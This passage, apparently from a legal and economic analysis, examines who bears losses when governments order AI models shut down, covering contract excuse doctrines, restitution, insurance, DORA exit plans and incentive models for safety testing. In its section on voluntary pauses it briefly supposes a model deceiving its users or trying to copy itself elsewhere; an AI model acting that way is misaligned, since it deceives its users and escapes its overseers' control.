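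Some suppliers instead make service credits the customer's only remedy. *When the Cloud goes down* (Yuskeselieva, 2026) applies the enterprise terms of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, to a six-hour outage. A customer paying $25,000 a month would get a credit of about $5,200 but lose $600,000, assuming, as Yuskeselieva does, that the outage cost it $100,000 an hour. Nixon Peabody, another law firm, advises customers to consider keeping the right to other remedies for long outages, so a large customer may well refuse a credits-only clause.

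Consumer law limits how much of the loss a deployer can pass on. Travers Smith's *B2C contracts* explains *Glaser v Atay* (2024), an English case in which barristers had agreed to represent Mrs Atay at a hearing for more than £80,000. Their terms made her pay in full even if the hearing did not go ahead for reasons beyond their control. The hearing was adjourned, and the Court of Appeal struck out the term as unfair because it put all the financial risk on her. The judges also refused to rewrite the term to make it fairer, so the barristers could not collect the unpaid instalments. A deployer that kept charging consumers for a tool a government had switched off would face the same objection.

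American sales law also protects business buyers. Under the UCC, they can generally leave a contract when the seller claims an excuse, even if the contract says otherwise, according to the official comment on the Hawaii State Legislature's site. If a court applied this rule to AI services, a matching clause could protect the deployer from damages but could not hold its customers to the contract through a long shutdown.

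### Money already paid and money falling due

Under American law, a supplier excused from damages because the contract is discharged must normally still refund fees that the customer paid in advance. Woodward's *The Law Of Quasi Contracts*, an early twentieth-century treatise, gives this as the general rule for goods destroyed before delivery. Perillo's *Restitution in the Second Restatement of Contracts* notes that the second Restatement's chapter on restitution also covers contracts discharged for impracticability or frustration, which the first Restatement's chapter mostly did not. A clause making fees non-refundable can override the rule.

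When a duty is only suspended, the money can still be owed later. In *Fitness International, LLC v. City Center Ventures, LLC* (Moore, 2024), the Minnesota Supreme Court applied section 269 of the Restatement, on temporary obstacles. Fitness International, the same chain that lost over its closed gym in Poway, had to close its gym in Hopkins, Minnesota, for about three and a half months in 2020 under state orders. It paid the rent under protest and sued to get back $334,922.71, including late fees. The court held that even if the closure had frustrated the lease, the tenant could only have paid late. The rent fell due once the orders ended, because paying it then was not materially more burdensome. Inconvenience or extra cost does not meet that test.

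The Hopkins ruling should not help a deployer charge for a tool that was off, because the landlord in that case had kept providing the building, whereas the deployer would have provided nothing. Under section 267 of the Restatement, a supplier's excuse does not oblige the customer to pay for what it did not get. The ruling is more dangerous for a buyer when a government forbids it to use a model that the developer can still supply. A defence contractor that stopped paying for Claude during the Pentagon's restrictions might owe all the arrears once the restrictions ended.

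English law used to let each party keep whatever money it held when the contract ended. In another case from the 1902 coronation, a man had agreed to pay £141 for the use of a room and had already paid £100 when the procession was cancelled, and he did not get it back. *Enforcement Of Restitution*, a section of Woodward's treatise, calls it a "strange doctrine" that he should pay £100 for nothing. The House of Lords abandoned the rule in 1942, when it let a Polish company recover £1,000 it had paid towards machinery that the war made it illegal to deliver.

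Parliament then passed the *Law Reform (Frustrated Contracts) Act 1943*. When a contract is frustrated, money already paid is recoverable and money still owed stops being payable. The court may let the recipient keep, or claim, enough to cover some or all of its expenses, but never more than the sums paid or payable before the contract ended. A party that has received a valuable benefit may also have to pay a just sum for it.

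The Act applies only to contracts governed by English law. Irish law governs Anthropic's standard contracts with British customers, and Ireland has no equivalent Act. A London deployer could therefore use the Act in a dispute with its own English clients but not in one with Anthropic. A 19-day outage would also be too short to frustrate most subscriptions.

### Judges who adjust the contract

German and French judges can change a contract's terms as well as enforce or end it. In Germany, several simpler rules apply first. A customer normally owes nothing for a service that could not be supplied, and a supplier normally owes damages only if it was at fault. Even without fault, a supplier can be liable if it gave a guarantee or accepted the risk of procuring what it sold. A deployer that promised a function might have accepted that risk.

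Section 313 of the German Civil Code covers the remaining cases. It applies when the circumstances on which a contract was based have changed seriously and the parties would have agreed to different terms if they had foreseen the change. A party that cannot reasonably be held to the original terms may then demand an adjustment or, if no reasonable adjustment is possible, leave the contract.

German courts tested section 313 after the pandemic closed a discount clothing shop in Chemnitz for a month in 2020. An appeal court in Dresden halved the rent. In January 2022 the Federal Court of Justice agreed that the section could apply but ruled that the rent should not be halved automatically. It told the lower court to consider the shop's lost turnover, any state aid and any insurance payments.

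Under Article 1195 of the French Civil Code, in force since 2016, a party may ask to renegotiate a contract if an unforeseeable change makes performance excessively onerous and the party had not accepted that risk. It must keep performing during the talks. If the talks fail and the parties cannot agree on what to do next, either may ask a judge to revise or end the contract.

The article does not help a supplier that a government has forbidden to perform, because it requires the supplier to keep performing. That supplier would have to plead force majeure instead. The article suits a deployer that has replaced a banned model with one costing five times as much and has a year left on a fixed-price contract. Parties may agree to bear the risk themselves, so a well-advised customer can exclude the article in advance.

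American law has a weak equivalent. The official comment published by the D.C. Council recommends adjustment where neither "excuse" nor "no excuse" would be just, but American judges rarely follow it. In 1980, a federal judge in Pennsylvania rewrote the price formula in an aluminium contract, and the decision drew heavy criticism.

### Nineteen days under four regimes

Suppose a government order takes a model out of service for 19 days. The deployer pays the developer $1,000 a day and receives $10,000 a day from its end customers, all paid in advance. The end customers lose $25,000 a day without the product, even if their fees are refunded. Over 19 days, these amounts total $19,000, $190,000 and $475,000.

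The total loss is $665,000, the sum of the two larger figures. The $190,000 already includes the $19,000, because the deployer would have paid it to the developer out of its revenue. The rules affect only who bears this loss. The table compares each party's position with what it would have been over a normal 19 days, assuming that nobody finds a substitute or saves any running costs.

| Regime | Developer loses | Deployer loses | End customers lose |
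|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's standard terms, no matching clause downstream | $0 | $665,000 | $0 |
| Matching clauses, no refunds | $0 | $0 | $665,000 |
| Matching clauses, with refunds | $19,000 | $171,000 | $475,000 |
| Discharge with restitution | $19,000 | $171,000 | $475,000 |
| Judge halves the fees in both contracts | $9,500 | $85,500 | $570,000 |

If the deployer's customer contract has no matching clause, the developer relies on its suspension clause and keeps the $19,000, assuming its fees are non-refundable, as OpenAI's are. The deployer promised its customer a working tool and has no excuse, so it refunds $190,000 and pays $475,000 in damages, which together are 35 times what it paid the developer for the period. If the deployer paid only for what it used, as Anthropic's customers often do, it would save the $19,000 and the developer would bear that loss instead.

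Matching clauses protect the deployer, but the result depends on whether they also cover fees. If neither supplier gives refunds, the end customers pay $190,000 for nothing and bear their own losses. Few businesses would knowingly accept those terms, and consumers could probably have them struck out. If both suppliers refund the fees, each gives up what it would have earned. In practice, the deployer would most likely refund its customers but get nothing back from the developer, and so lose $190,000.

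Discharge with restitution produces the same figures as matching clauses with refunds if the law excuses the deployer as well as the developer. The two differ on day 20 because discharge has ended the contracts. The suppliers must also return fees for later months, and the deployer has to win its customers back. If the deployer had spent $30,000 setting up the tool for these customers, an English court could let it keep up to that amount of their refunds under the 1943 Act. Keeping all $30,000 would cut the deployer's loss to $141,000 and raise the customers' loss to $505,000.

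Judicial adjustment would matter most where the fees did not lapse, for instance because an annual licence covered a software package and only the part that used the model stopped working. If a judge halved the fees in both contracts, the developer would return $9,500 and the deployer $95,000. The end customers would still bear their $475,000 loss unless the deployer had been at fault, had given a guarantee or had accepted the risk of procuring a model.

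But the same judge would seldom hear both disputes. A German court might halve what German customers owe the deployer, and an arbitrator in San Francisco might apply the developer's standard terms as written. The deployer would then return $95,000 to its customers and recover nothing from the developer.

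## How the allocation affects spending on fallbacks and on safety

The parties in the 19-day example had no chance to prepare, so they lost $665,000 under every rule. In practice, a deployer can pay for a fallback, meaning a second model, supplier or manual process that keeps its work going. A developer can pay for more testing before release, so that a government is less likely to find a reason to step in. Each will spend more if it expects to bear the loss itself, so the rule that allocates the loss also affects its likely size.

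### The superior risk bearer

In the best-known economic account of excuse, *Impossibility and Related Doctrines in Contract Law* (1977), Richard Posner and Andrew Rosenfield argued that courts should put the risk of an unexpected event on the superior risk bearer, the party that can prevent, reduce or insure against the loss most cheaply.

They reasoned that sensible parties would choose this rule themselves, as Shawn Bayern explains in a 2019 review on Jotwell, a site where law professors review recent scholarship. Suppose a customer could avoid an outage for $30,000 and its supplier could avoid it for $10,000. If a draft contract leaves the risk with the customer, the parties can move it to the supplier and raise the price by $20,000. The customer then saves $10,000 and the supplier gains $10,000. A court that fills a gap in the contract this way gives the parties the deal they would have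 made.

*In Defense of the Impossibility Defense* quotes Posner and Rosenfield as finding no functional difference between the excuse doctrines of impossibility, frustration and impracticability.

As a judge, Posner illustrated the test with a farmer who sells a crop in advance to a grain elevator and then loses it to blight. Courts usually excuse the farmer. He already had every reason to prevent the blight, so making him pay damages would not make him much more careful. The elevator can absorb the loss more easily because it buys from many farmers, and blight seldom hits all of them in one season.

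Under the test, the developer is better placed to prevent a government shutdown, because it knows the model, talks to officials and can add safeguards, but the deployer is better placed to limit the damage, because it knows which of its work depends on the model and can keep a second one ready. The developer is like the farmer in that an order hits all its customers at once, while a deployer can buy from several developers that will seldom lose their models at the same time. But the farmer loses his whole crop, whereas the developer may lose much less than its customers do, so it may have less reason to prevent a shutdown than the farmer has to prevent blight.

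### Why courts struggle to apply the test

Bayern lists two objections to the test. Mel Eisenberg, a contracts scholar, thinks courts probably could not administer it. Bayern himself argues that rational parties need not care much about the small savings from placing a remote risk correctly, and that it becomes very hard to predict what they would have agreed to once they have other concerns.

Benoliel (2020), in *The Impossibility Doctrine in Commercial Contracts*, checked the prediction against 1,926 contracts that companies had disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Most of the parties had not adopted the superior risk bearer test. According to Bayern, a majority had left the default rule alone. None of the others had written the test into their contracts, and few of their clauses seemed consistent with it. Benoliel's explanation is that the test costs a lot to apply and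 gives uncertain results.

These findings count against the claim that businesses want judges to apply the formula. They are weaker evidence about who should bear a particular risk, because a clause can assign that risk sensibly without mentioning the theory. Companies that file contracts with the Commission are also much larger than a typical software start-up.

Posner has shown the same reluctance to second-guess a business's precautions. In Posner (2009), *Wisconsin Electric Power Company v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*, an electricity company paid a railway $13.20 a ton to carry coal from one Colorado mine if the railway could refill its wagons with iron ore for the return trip, and $15.63 if it could not. When the steel mill that bought the ore closed, the railway charged the higher rate. The electricity company argued that the railway should have looked for other freight. Posner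 replied that courts could not manage disputes about whether the railway had searched hard enough. A judge would find it at least as hard to decide whether a software company should have kept a second AI model, and how good that model should have been.

Eric Posner (2002) takes the criticism further in *Economic Analysis of Contract Law After Three Decades*, arguing that the simple economic models predict the wrong legal rules and that the complicated ones depend on facts nobody can measure in practice. Procaccia (2025), in *Contractual Accidents*, agrees that economists have largely failed to justify the rules on excuse, but blames their model and thinks the rules are compatible with economic welfare.

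The test matters less to a court when the contract expressly assigns the risk. Richard Posner wrote in the coal case that excuse has no place in such contracts, and the standard terms of Anthropic and OpenAI assign most of the risk to their customers. For AI services, the economic theory is mainly useful for judging whether those terms lead to sensible spending.

### When both sides can take precautions

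Cooter's *Unity in Tort, Contract, and Property* (1985) uses "precaution" to mean any action that reduces harm, including a customer's decision to rely less on a supplier's promise. It describes a "paradox of compensation". If the supplier pays for the customer's whole loss, the supplier has good reason to avoid a breach, but the customer has no reason to limit the damage. If the supplier pays nothing, these incentives reverse.

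In an example from Eric Posner's *Contract Remedies* (1997), a breach will cost a customer $100, or $50 if the customer first spends $10 on a precaution. With no right to damages, the customer spends the $10. With full damages, it recovers whatever it loses, so it would gain nothing by spending the $10. If it receives a fixed $50 whether or not it takes the precaution, it spends the $10, because it keeps the $50 that the precaution saves.

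The fixed sum need not equal the loss to lead the customer to take the precaution. Posner shows that a payment of $200 would also do so, but a payment that large would make the supplier spend too much on avoiding a breach. A payment equal to the loss that remains after the customer has taken sensible precautions would give both parties the right incentives. Posner notes that no default rule of contract law provides this.

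The duty to mitigate denies damages for losses the deployer could have avoided, but it applies only after a breach. Courts do not normally reduce a deployer's damages for failing to test a second model three months before the breach, even though such testing often determines whether a switch takes two hours or two weeks.

Full damages can also lead a customer to tie itself too closely to one supplier. In an example from Posner's 2002 article, a buyer can adapt its factory to goods it has ordered. The goods are worth $100 to it with no adaptation, $120 if it spends $5 and $128 if it spends $10. If delivery is certain, spending $10 is best, because it leaves the buyer with $118 after that expense, compared with $115 if it spends $5. If delivery is only 50% likely, spending $5 is better, with an expected gain of $55 compared with $54. A buyer that will receive full damages ignores the risk and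 spends $10 anyway. A deployer might likewise rewrite its whole product around one model's strengths if it expected the developer to pay for any interruption.

### One developer and ten deployers

Suppose one developer supplies ten deployers, and each year there is a 10% chance that a government will shut the model down. A shutdown would cost the developer $200,000 and each deployer $500,000. A deployer that has spent $10,000 on a fallback would lose $100,000 instead. The developer can spend $30,000 on safety testing, which would cut the chance of a shutdown to 4%.

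If nobody prepares, a shutdown costs $5.2 million in total, so the expected cost is $520,000. Any precaution improves on that, but which ones the parties take depends on who pays.

**The developer is fully excused.** A deployer expects to lose $50,000 without a fallback. With one, it spends $10,000 and expects to lose another $10,000, so it builds the fallback. The developer considers only its own $200,000 loss. Testing would lower the chance of a shutdown by six percentage points, reducing the developer's expected loss by $12,000. Testing costs $30,000, so the developer does not test. The total expected cost is $220,000, made up of $100,000 for ten fallbacks and a 10% chance of losing $1.2 million.

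**The developer owes full damages.** Every deployer recovers whatever it loses, so building a fallback would only leave it $10,000 worse off. None of them builds one. The developer stands to lose $5.2 million in a shutdown. Testing saves it 6% of that on average, or $312,000, so it tests. The expected total is $30,000 for testing plus 4% of $5.2 million, or $238,000.

**The developer owes each deployer a fixed $100,000.** The payment is the same with or without a fallback, so a deployer that builds one reduces its own loss in a shutdown by $400,000. At a 4% risk of shutdown, that reduction is worth $16,000, more than the fallback's $10,000 cost, so the deployer builds it. The developer would lose $1.2 million in a shutdown, and it tests because testing reduces its expected loss by $72,000. The expected total is $178,000, made up of $130,000 for the precautions and 4% of $1.2 million.

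| Rule | Developer tests? | Deployers build fallbacks? | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer fully excused | No | Yes | $220,000 |
| Full damages | Yes | No | $238,000 |
| Fixed payment of $100,000 per deployer | Yes | Yes | $178,000 |

Full excuse does better than full damages here only because of the particular numbers used. If a fallback cost $12,000, the two rules would give almost equal results, $240,000 and $238,000.

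The fixed payment does not have to be exact. The developer will test as long as it stands to lose at least $500,000 in a shutdown, because 6% of that covers the $30,000 cost of testing. It would lose $200,000 of its own, so paying $30,000 to each of the ten deployers brings the total to $500,000. This weakens the objection that courts lack information, since a rough figure in the contract can still give the developer enough reason to test.

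Both sides could also gain from replacing full excuse with the fixed payment. Under full excuse, the developer and each deployer have an expected cost of $20,000. Under the fixed payment, the developer's expected cost rises to $78,000 and each deployer's falls to $10,000. If the developer raised its price by $8,000 a year per deployer, it would be $22,000 better off than under full excuse, and each deployer would be $2,000 better off.

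### Why the standard terms don't look like this

Eric Posner reports a common economic argument that even a supplier with market power has reason to offer the terms its customers want, because it can charge for them, and that it usually exploits its power through the price. By that reasoning, developers would already offer a fixed payment if deployers were willing to cover its cost.

One reason deployers may not negotiate shutdown payments is that a single deployer gains little safety by doing so. If only one of the ten negotiates a $100,000 payment, the developer stands to lose $300,000 in a shutdown. Testing would save it $18,000, which is less than testing costs, so the developer would pay that deployer after a shutdown but still wouldn't test. Testing breaks even with three such contracts and is clearly worthwhile with four. All ten deployers then benefit, including the six that paid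 nothing extra, so a deployer that understands this may well wait for the others to pay.

The developer could avoid the problem by including the payment in its standard contract. But that would work only if customers noticed the clause and valued it, and a shutdown was an obscure risk until June 2026.

The developer may also not know how much each customer would lose. A payment of $100,000 could be far too much for a firm that uses the model to draft newsletters and far too little for a hospital. Freight companies deal with this by limiting their liability and selling separate coverage for expensive goods, as Eric Posner notes in *Contract Remedies*. A developer could sell an ordinary service and a more expensive one that includes compensation for interruptions. Customers with the most to lose would then identify themselves by choosing the more expensive service.

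Under full damages, the developer could also get fallbacks built by paying for them. After testing, each fallback would save it $16,000 in expected damages, so it could give every deployer the $10,000 and come out ahead. That would bring the total down to $178,000. This might be practical with ten customers, but with hundreds of thousands, the developer could not check that each had built a working fallback.

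The coal contract in the *Wisconsin Electric* case is a simple drafting model. Its clause changed the price if a named event occurred, without excusing anyone from performing, and the court enforced that price without asking who could have borne the risk more cheaply. A fixed payment for each week of a shutdown would work the same way, although California's restriction on promises to pay for government-ordered stoppages could make part of it unenforceable. Courts refuse to enforce a fixed sum that is unreasonably high, which is a reason to base the payment on the loss a prepared deployer would suffer.

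### Orders that testing cannot prevent

The example assumes that testing makes a shutdown less likely. If the government orders the shutdown for political reasons, the developer's $30,000 of testing may have no effect. Testing would then be pointless, and the expected cost would be $220,000 under either full excuse or the fixed payment. Under full damages, no deployer would build a fallback, and the expected cost would be $520,000.

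The June order could support either reading. Mishcon de Reya doubted at the time that it came from neutral regulators, given the government's earlier dispute with Anthropic. But Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the jailbreak, so safety work seems to have helped end the shutdown, whatever the reason for the order.

Most shutdown risks will be part safety and part political. Suppose testing removes 60% of the risk that comes from genuine safety concerns and none of the political risk. Once every deployer has a fallback, a shutdown costs $1.2 million, so removing one percentage point of risk saves an expected $12,000, and testing has to remove 2.5 points to pay for itself. It will if safety concerns account for at least 4.2 of the original ten points. A developer that owes the fixed $100,000 would make the same calculation, because its own loss and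 the payments also add up to $1.2 million.

But liability gives developers a reason to do anything that makes a shutdown less likely, including things unrelated to safety. A developer that would have owed its customers millions of dollars after an order would have had a stronger reason to accept the Pentagon's terms on weapons and surveillance in February 2026. If the aim is to encourage testing, a payment that applies only when the order cites a safety defect would be better targeted. It would also lead to disputes about the government's real motives, which could be hard to settle when an order comes with no explanation, as with Lutnick's letter.

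### Developers that cannot pay

A liability rule influences a developer only up to the amount the developer can pay. Economists call a party that cannot pay its debts judgment-proof. In the example, a start-up with less than $300,000 available to pay its customers will not test, however much it legally owes them.

Deployers that know this will build fallbacks, with the same result as under full excuse. Deployers that trust the promise of full damages will not, and the expected cost will return to $520,000. A promise from a financially weak developer can therefore be worse than no promise, so deployers have good reason to check a developer's finances before relying on a generous clause.

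Liability caps have the same effect on rich developers. Suppose each of the ten deployers pays $20,000 a year and the contract limits damages to 12 months' fees. The developer can then owe them at most $200,000 in total. With its own loss of $200,000, it has $400,000 at stake, and testing would save it only $24,000, so it won't test. If each deployer paid $60,000 a year, the same cap would leave $800,000 at stake and the developer would test. A cap tied to fees therefore weakens the incentive to test most when customers pay little for a service their business depends on heavily. This is true of many firms that build products on an AI model.

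The largest developers can afford to pay more, but their losses would also be much larger. Every customer of a withdrawn model would claim at about the same time, just when the developer had lost the model's revenue. An 18-day outage could leave a developer owing less than it is worth, while a year-long outage could leave it owing more.

### Bans that disable every fallback

A second AI supplier is useful only if the shutdown order does not cover it, as was the case with the June order. An industry-wide ban would remove both the main model and the substitute.

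Suppose three of the ten percentage points of risk come from an industry-wide ban, which one developer's testing cannot prevent. The other seven come from orders against this developer alone, and testing cuts that to one point. The total risk after testing is still 4%, but a fallback now helps in only one shutdown out of four. It saves a deployer an expected $4,000 and costs $10,000, so fallbacks are not worth building once the developer has tested.

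| Precautions taken | Expected total cost with a 3% risk of an industry-wide ban |
|---|---|
| None | $520,000 |
| Fallbacks only | $340,000 |
| Testing only | $238,000 |
| Both | $298,000 |

The ranking of the rules now changes. If the developer is excused, it still won't test, the deployers build fallbacks, and the expected cost is $340,000. Under full damages, the developer tests and the deployers don't build fallbacks, for an expected cost of $238,000. The fixed payment also results in $238,000, because the deployers find that a fallback is no longer worth its price. In all these cases, the fixed payment has the lowest expected cost or ties for it, because it leaves each side to weigh its own precaution against the loss that precaution would avoid.

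Neither precaution reduces the remaining $156,000 of expected loss from the ban. Only a fallback that uses no AI model of the banned kind would, such as staff who can still do the work by hand. That costs more than a contract with a second supplier and gets harder to maintain as experienced staff leave.

### What firms did after June

The example shows what firms should do if they calculate carefully. Evidence of what they did after June 2026 is limited, and much of it comes from people with products or services to sell.

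Legal software companies advertise that their products can work with different models, but such advertising is weak evidence that customers could have switched in an emergency. June was also a weak test, because most large companies had not yet integrated the new models. A firm that had used Fable 5 for three days could return to the model it was using the week before.

The Pentagon dispute is better evidence of the cost of switching, because contractors had used Claude for longer and, according to their trade associations, had to re-engineer products. It does not show how many firms later kept a second supplier as a precaution.

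Switching to a cheaper or older model from the same developer is the easiest fallback, since it may need no new contract or data protection review. It worked in June because the order named only two models, but it would fail against an order like the Pentagon's, which targeted Anthropic as a supplier. Multi-supplier routing, where software sends each request to one of several developers' models, covers both kinds of order. However, it adds running costs, because the deployer must test its prompts on every model and retest whenever one changes.

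When Fable 5 was shut down in June, routing software could have sent the same requests to other models. Jordaan, in *What the Fable 5 shutdown teaches every business that runs on AI*, argues that routing would not have helped in a case like Fable 5, because once a model is gone there is nothing left to route to. That would be right about a task that only Fable 5 could do, or about an industry-wide ban. Jordaan writes for Codekeeper, which sells escrow, a service that stores a copy of a customer's software with a third party and releases it if the supplier fails.

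Codekeeper says almost none of the deposits are complete and usable when it first checks them, but it charges for those checks. It is still sensible for a deployer to keep its own copies of its prompts, settings and test results, because copies are cheap and moving to another model takes much longer without them. But escrow could not have restored access to Fable 5. A customer that buys access through an API has no copy of the model to deposit, and even if it had one, the order would have forbidden Anthropic to give foreigners access to it.

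An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, is a stronger protection because the developer cannot switch off a copy already on the deployer's own servers. A government could still forbid its use, and the deployer has to pay for the machines and staff to run it. Firms outside the United States may have few alternatives of the same quality. Mishcon de Reya wrote in June that no model developed in the UK could compete with Fable 5 or Mythos 5 and that the gap would not close quickly, despite a £500 million government fund for domestic AI.

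A survey of these effects would be more useful if it asked firms when they last ran live work on a second supplier's model, how long the switch took and how much worse the results were. Asking only whether they have a second supplier would reveal little, because many firms can answer yes if someone there has an account with another supplier.

### Exit plans for EU financial firms

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since 17 January 2025, requires banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU to plan for the loss of outside technology services. Jordaan says auditors now expect tested plans for all critical software under DORA, which is roughly right but leaves out how the duty works.

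Under Article 28(8), a firm must have an exit strategy for every technology service that supports a "critical or important function". It must be able to leave the service without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming its service to clients. It must write the plan down, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move its data and the service to another supplier or bring them in-house. The plan must consider risks including the supplier's failure, a fall in quality and any material risk to the continuous operation of the service, which clearly covers a shutdown order.

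A bank would probably need such a plan if it uses a model to decide on loans, but probably not if it uses the model to polish internal memos. Before signing a contract for a critical function, the bank must also assess under Article 29 whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the bank already depends too heavily on that supplier.

DORA's contract rules are less suited to a sudden shutdown order. Article 30 requires contracts for critical functions to include a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the firm moves away. That works if a supplier raises its prices or leaves the market. But if a government bans the model, the supplier cannot lawfully keep providing it, and a bank whose exit plan relies on a six-month transition would have no service from the first day. For the first hours and weeks, the bank would depend on its business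 continuity plan, which DORA also requires and which should cover running the function without the supplier.

DORA binds the bank, not the software company that sells it a tool, though the bank will try to pass the requirements on through its contracts. DORA therefore makes some customers build fallbacks regardless of who bears the loss. If two of the ten deployers in the example were banks under this duty, two deployers would build fallbacks under full damages instead of none, and the expected total would fall from $238,000 to $226,000. If the duty covered all ten, the total would fall to $178,000, the same as under the fixed payment. Making the developer liable for the loss and separately requiring its customers to take reasonable precautions is the other solution to Cooter's problem.

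Regulators need to be able to tell a working fallback from a document that describes one. They are better placed than judges to do this because they can ask for test results before anything goes wrong. Mishcon de Reya expects regulators to question firms that depend on a single foreign AI supplier. The UK, which left the EU before DORA was adopted, has its own operational resilience rules for banks and insurers.

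### Whether insurance pays for a government order

Richard Posner's "superior risk bearer" can be the party that can insure against the risk most cheaply. In *Wisconsin Electric*, he described a supplier's strict liability for breach as a kind of insurance. Excusing the supplier limits that insurance, just as a fire policy may exclude fires caused by war. A deployer whose developer would be excused might therefore look for an insurance policy to replace that protection.

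Ordinary business interruption insurance is unlikely to cover a government-ordered AI shutdown. Standard American policies pay for lost income only if direct physical loss or damage to property caused the interruption, and a letter from the Commerce Secretary causes neither. Many policies also cover orders by a civil authority, but a widely used American form limits this to cases where damage to nearby property leads the authorities to bar access to the area. An order about software in a distant data centre involves neither nearby damage nor barred access.

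Insurers and their customers went to court over similar wording after the pandemic closures. Most American appeals courts decided that an order closing a restaurant was not physical loss or damage. The North Carolina Supreme Court disagreed in December 2024, holding that restaurants suffered a direct physical loss when government orders stopped them from using their dining rooms. That decision would probably not help a deployer, because it can still use its offices and computers.

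In England, the wording of the policies led to a different result. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled largely for policyholders whose insurance covered outbreaks of disease or official restrictions on the use of premises and did not require physical damage. Those policies concerned a place of business, whereas a deployer would need one that covers the loss of a named service.

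Cyber insurance comes closer to covering a shutdown. Many policies cover income that a firm loses when a technology supplier's systems fail, usually after a waiting period of some hours. But they typically require a hack or an accidental failure, and Anthropic switched Fable 5 off deliberately while its systems were working normally. Cyber policies also commonly exclude losses from government action. Deployers have particular reason to check for that exclusion, since it could defeat a claim even under a policy that covers any outage.

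Specialist insurers sell political risk cover, which can pay when a government cancels a licence or imposes an embargo. The usual buyers are exporters and companies with foreign investments. A European business that depends on an American AI model has a similar problem, because a foreign government can cut off a service the business has paid for. A broker might be able to adapt a political risk policy to cover this.

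Insurers have reason to be careful about covering shutdown orders. The grain elevator was well placed to bear the risk of blight because its losses were spread out, but an order against a popular model would bring claims from all its insured deployers on the same day. An industry-wide ban would bring even more. An insurer could limit its exposure by capping the total it pays for any one order, or by covering only orders against a single developer.

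An insurance policy that paid a fixed sum for each shutdown, whatever the customer lost, would preserve the deployer's reason to build a fallback. It would affect safety testing only if the developer bought it. Suppose the developer in the ten-deployer example insured the $1 million it would owe in fixed payments, and the insurer charged the expected cost. The premium would be $100,000 without testing and $40,000 with it. Testing would therefore save the developer $60,000 in premiums and $12,000 in its own expected loss, a total of $72,000, the same as if it paid the deployers itself. The deployers would also have a solvent company to pay them if the developer failed. However, the insurer would have to judge whether the developer's testing had lowered the risk, and it would have very few past shutdowns to learn from.

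## How the allocation affects support for and resistance to safety interventions

Whoever bears the loss from a shutdown order has a reason to oppose it. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms, deployers and end customers bear most of the loss, so developers would presumably accept orders more readily than their customers. The little direct evidence on this comes from one deployer's lawsuit in June 2026, Anthropic's conduct in its two disputes with the government, and older shutdowns of oil wells and nuclear reactors.

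### Developers: stop now or wait for the order

A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a model it already sells can withdraw the model at once or keep selling until a government stops it. If its contracts have no suspension clause, a government order will usually excuse it from performing, but its own decision to withdraw the model usually will not. Macalloy, the company that lost in New York even though its clause listed "plant shutdown", had closed its plant "voluntarily" because of costly environmental regulations, according to Quinn Emanuel. It would have had a much better defence if a regulator had ordered the closure.

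Suppose a model earns its developer $1 million a day, and an unexcused outage would cost another $2 million a day in damages under negotiated contracts. The developer finds a flaw that takes ten days to repair, whether or not the model is on sale. If the developer reports the flaw, the regulator takes seven days to order a shutdown. The model would be offline for ten days if the developer paused it at once, but for only three if the developer waited for the order.

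| Rule on damages | Cost of pausing at once | Cost of waiting for the order | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only ordered stops are excused | $30 million | $3 million | $27 million |
| Neither kind of stop is excused | $30 million | $9 million | $21 million |
| Both kinds are excused | $10 million | $3 million | $7 million |

A developer always keeps some revenue by waiting to stop, so no damages rule fully removes the incentive to delay. Requiring it to pay damages for both voluntary and ordered stops helps little, because each day of delay then saves it both damages and revenue. Excusing both kinds of stop helps much more. These figures exclude anything the developer would owe to people harmed during those seven days, which may be its strongest reason to stop early.

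A clause that excuses nonperformance during voluntary pauses would be easy to abuse, since a developer could retire an unprofitable model and call that a safety measure. The contract could limit the clause to pauses that the developer reports to a regulator, with evidence of the danger, and ends once it has fixed the problem.

A developer that wants a shutdown order faces another difficulty, because a seller that colludes in bringing about the government's intervention loses its excuse for nonperformance. An honest report of a real danger should not count as collusion, but a cautious lawyer might still advise the developer to report the facts without requesting an order.

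### How far the standard terms remove the problem

Anthropic's standard terms largely protect it either way. Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes there is "a risk to or attack on any of the Services". A hacker inside its systems would clearly be such a risk. A model that could help someone design a weapon endangers the public, which is not obviously a risk "to" the service. A customer could not rely on the usual rule that unclear wording counts against the party that wrote it, because under clause M.6 neither party is the drafter.

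The dispute may not matter much, because the terms don't specify a model and Anthropic can end the whole contract for any reason on 30 days' notice. A customer that proved a breach would therefore struggle to claim more than about a month of losses, and the liability cap and the exclusion of lost profits would reduce its claim further.

OpenAI has more to lose from a voluntary pause because it promises to deliver its services for the whole term. It may suspend access to prevent a "Security Emergency", but section 17 of the agreement defines this as a use of the services, by the customer or its end users, that could reasonably cause harm. If OpenAI discovered that a model was deceiving its users or trying to copy itself elsewhere, the danger would come from the model, not from a customer's use. OpenAI could reply that every use of such a model creates a credible risk of harm. But the agreement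 also requires it to make reasonable efforts to tailor a suspension narrowly, which is hard to reconcile with cutting off everyone.

A voluntary pause could also put OpenAI's liability cap at risk. The cap does not apply to wilful misconduct, and a customer could argue that a deliberate pause qualifies. *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994) weakens that argument. In that case, New York's highest court read a similar exception for "willful acts" as covering truly harmful conduct, not a business's deliberate decision to stop performing for its own economic reasons. An arbitrator applying California law need not follow that decision, but would have good reason to.

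OpenAI can avoid most of this by labelling a powerful model a preview, because its agreement lets it change beta services at any time without notice and accept no liability for them. A developer that wants to stay free to withdraw a model could keep it in preview for months, though large customers might then hesitate to build on it.

Nobody has produced evidence that contract liability has influenced a developer's decision to pause. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* says Anthropic took Fable 5 down "voluntarily in a manner of speaking", since it acted under threat of penalties. The government says Anthropic had refused to act earlier that day. Anthropic's standard terms gave it little to fear from customers, so lost revenue and its belief that the jailbreak was trivial explain a refusal better than contract liability does. By contrast, OpenAI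 paused some training in the autumn of 2026 without a court order, but a training pause doesn't interrupt anyone's service, so it carried little contract risk.

### Limits that developers agree among themselves

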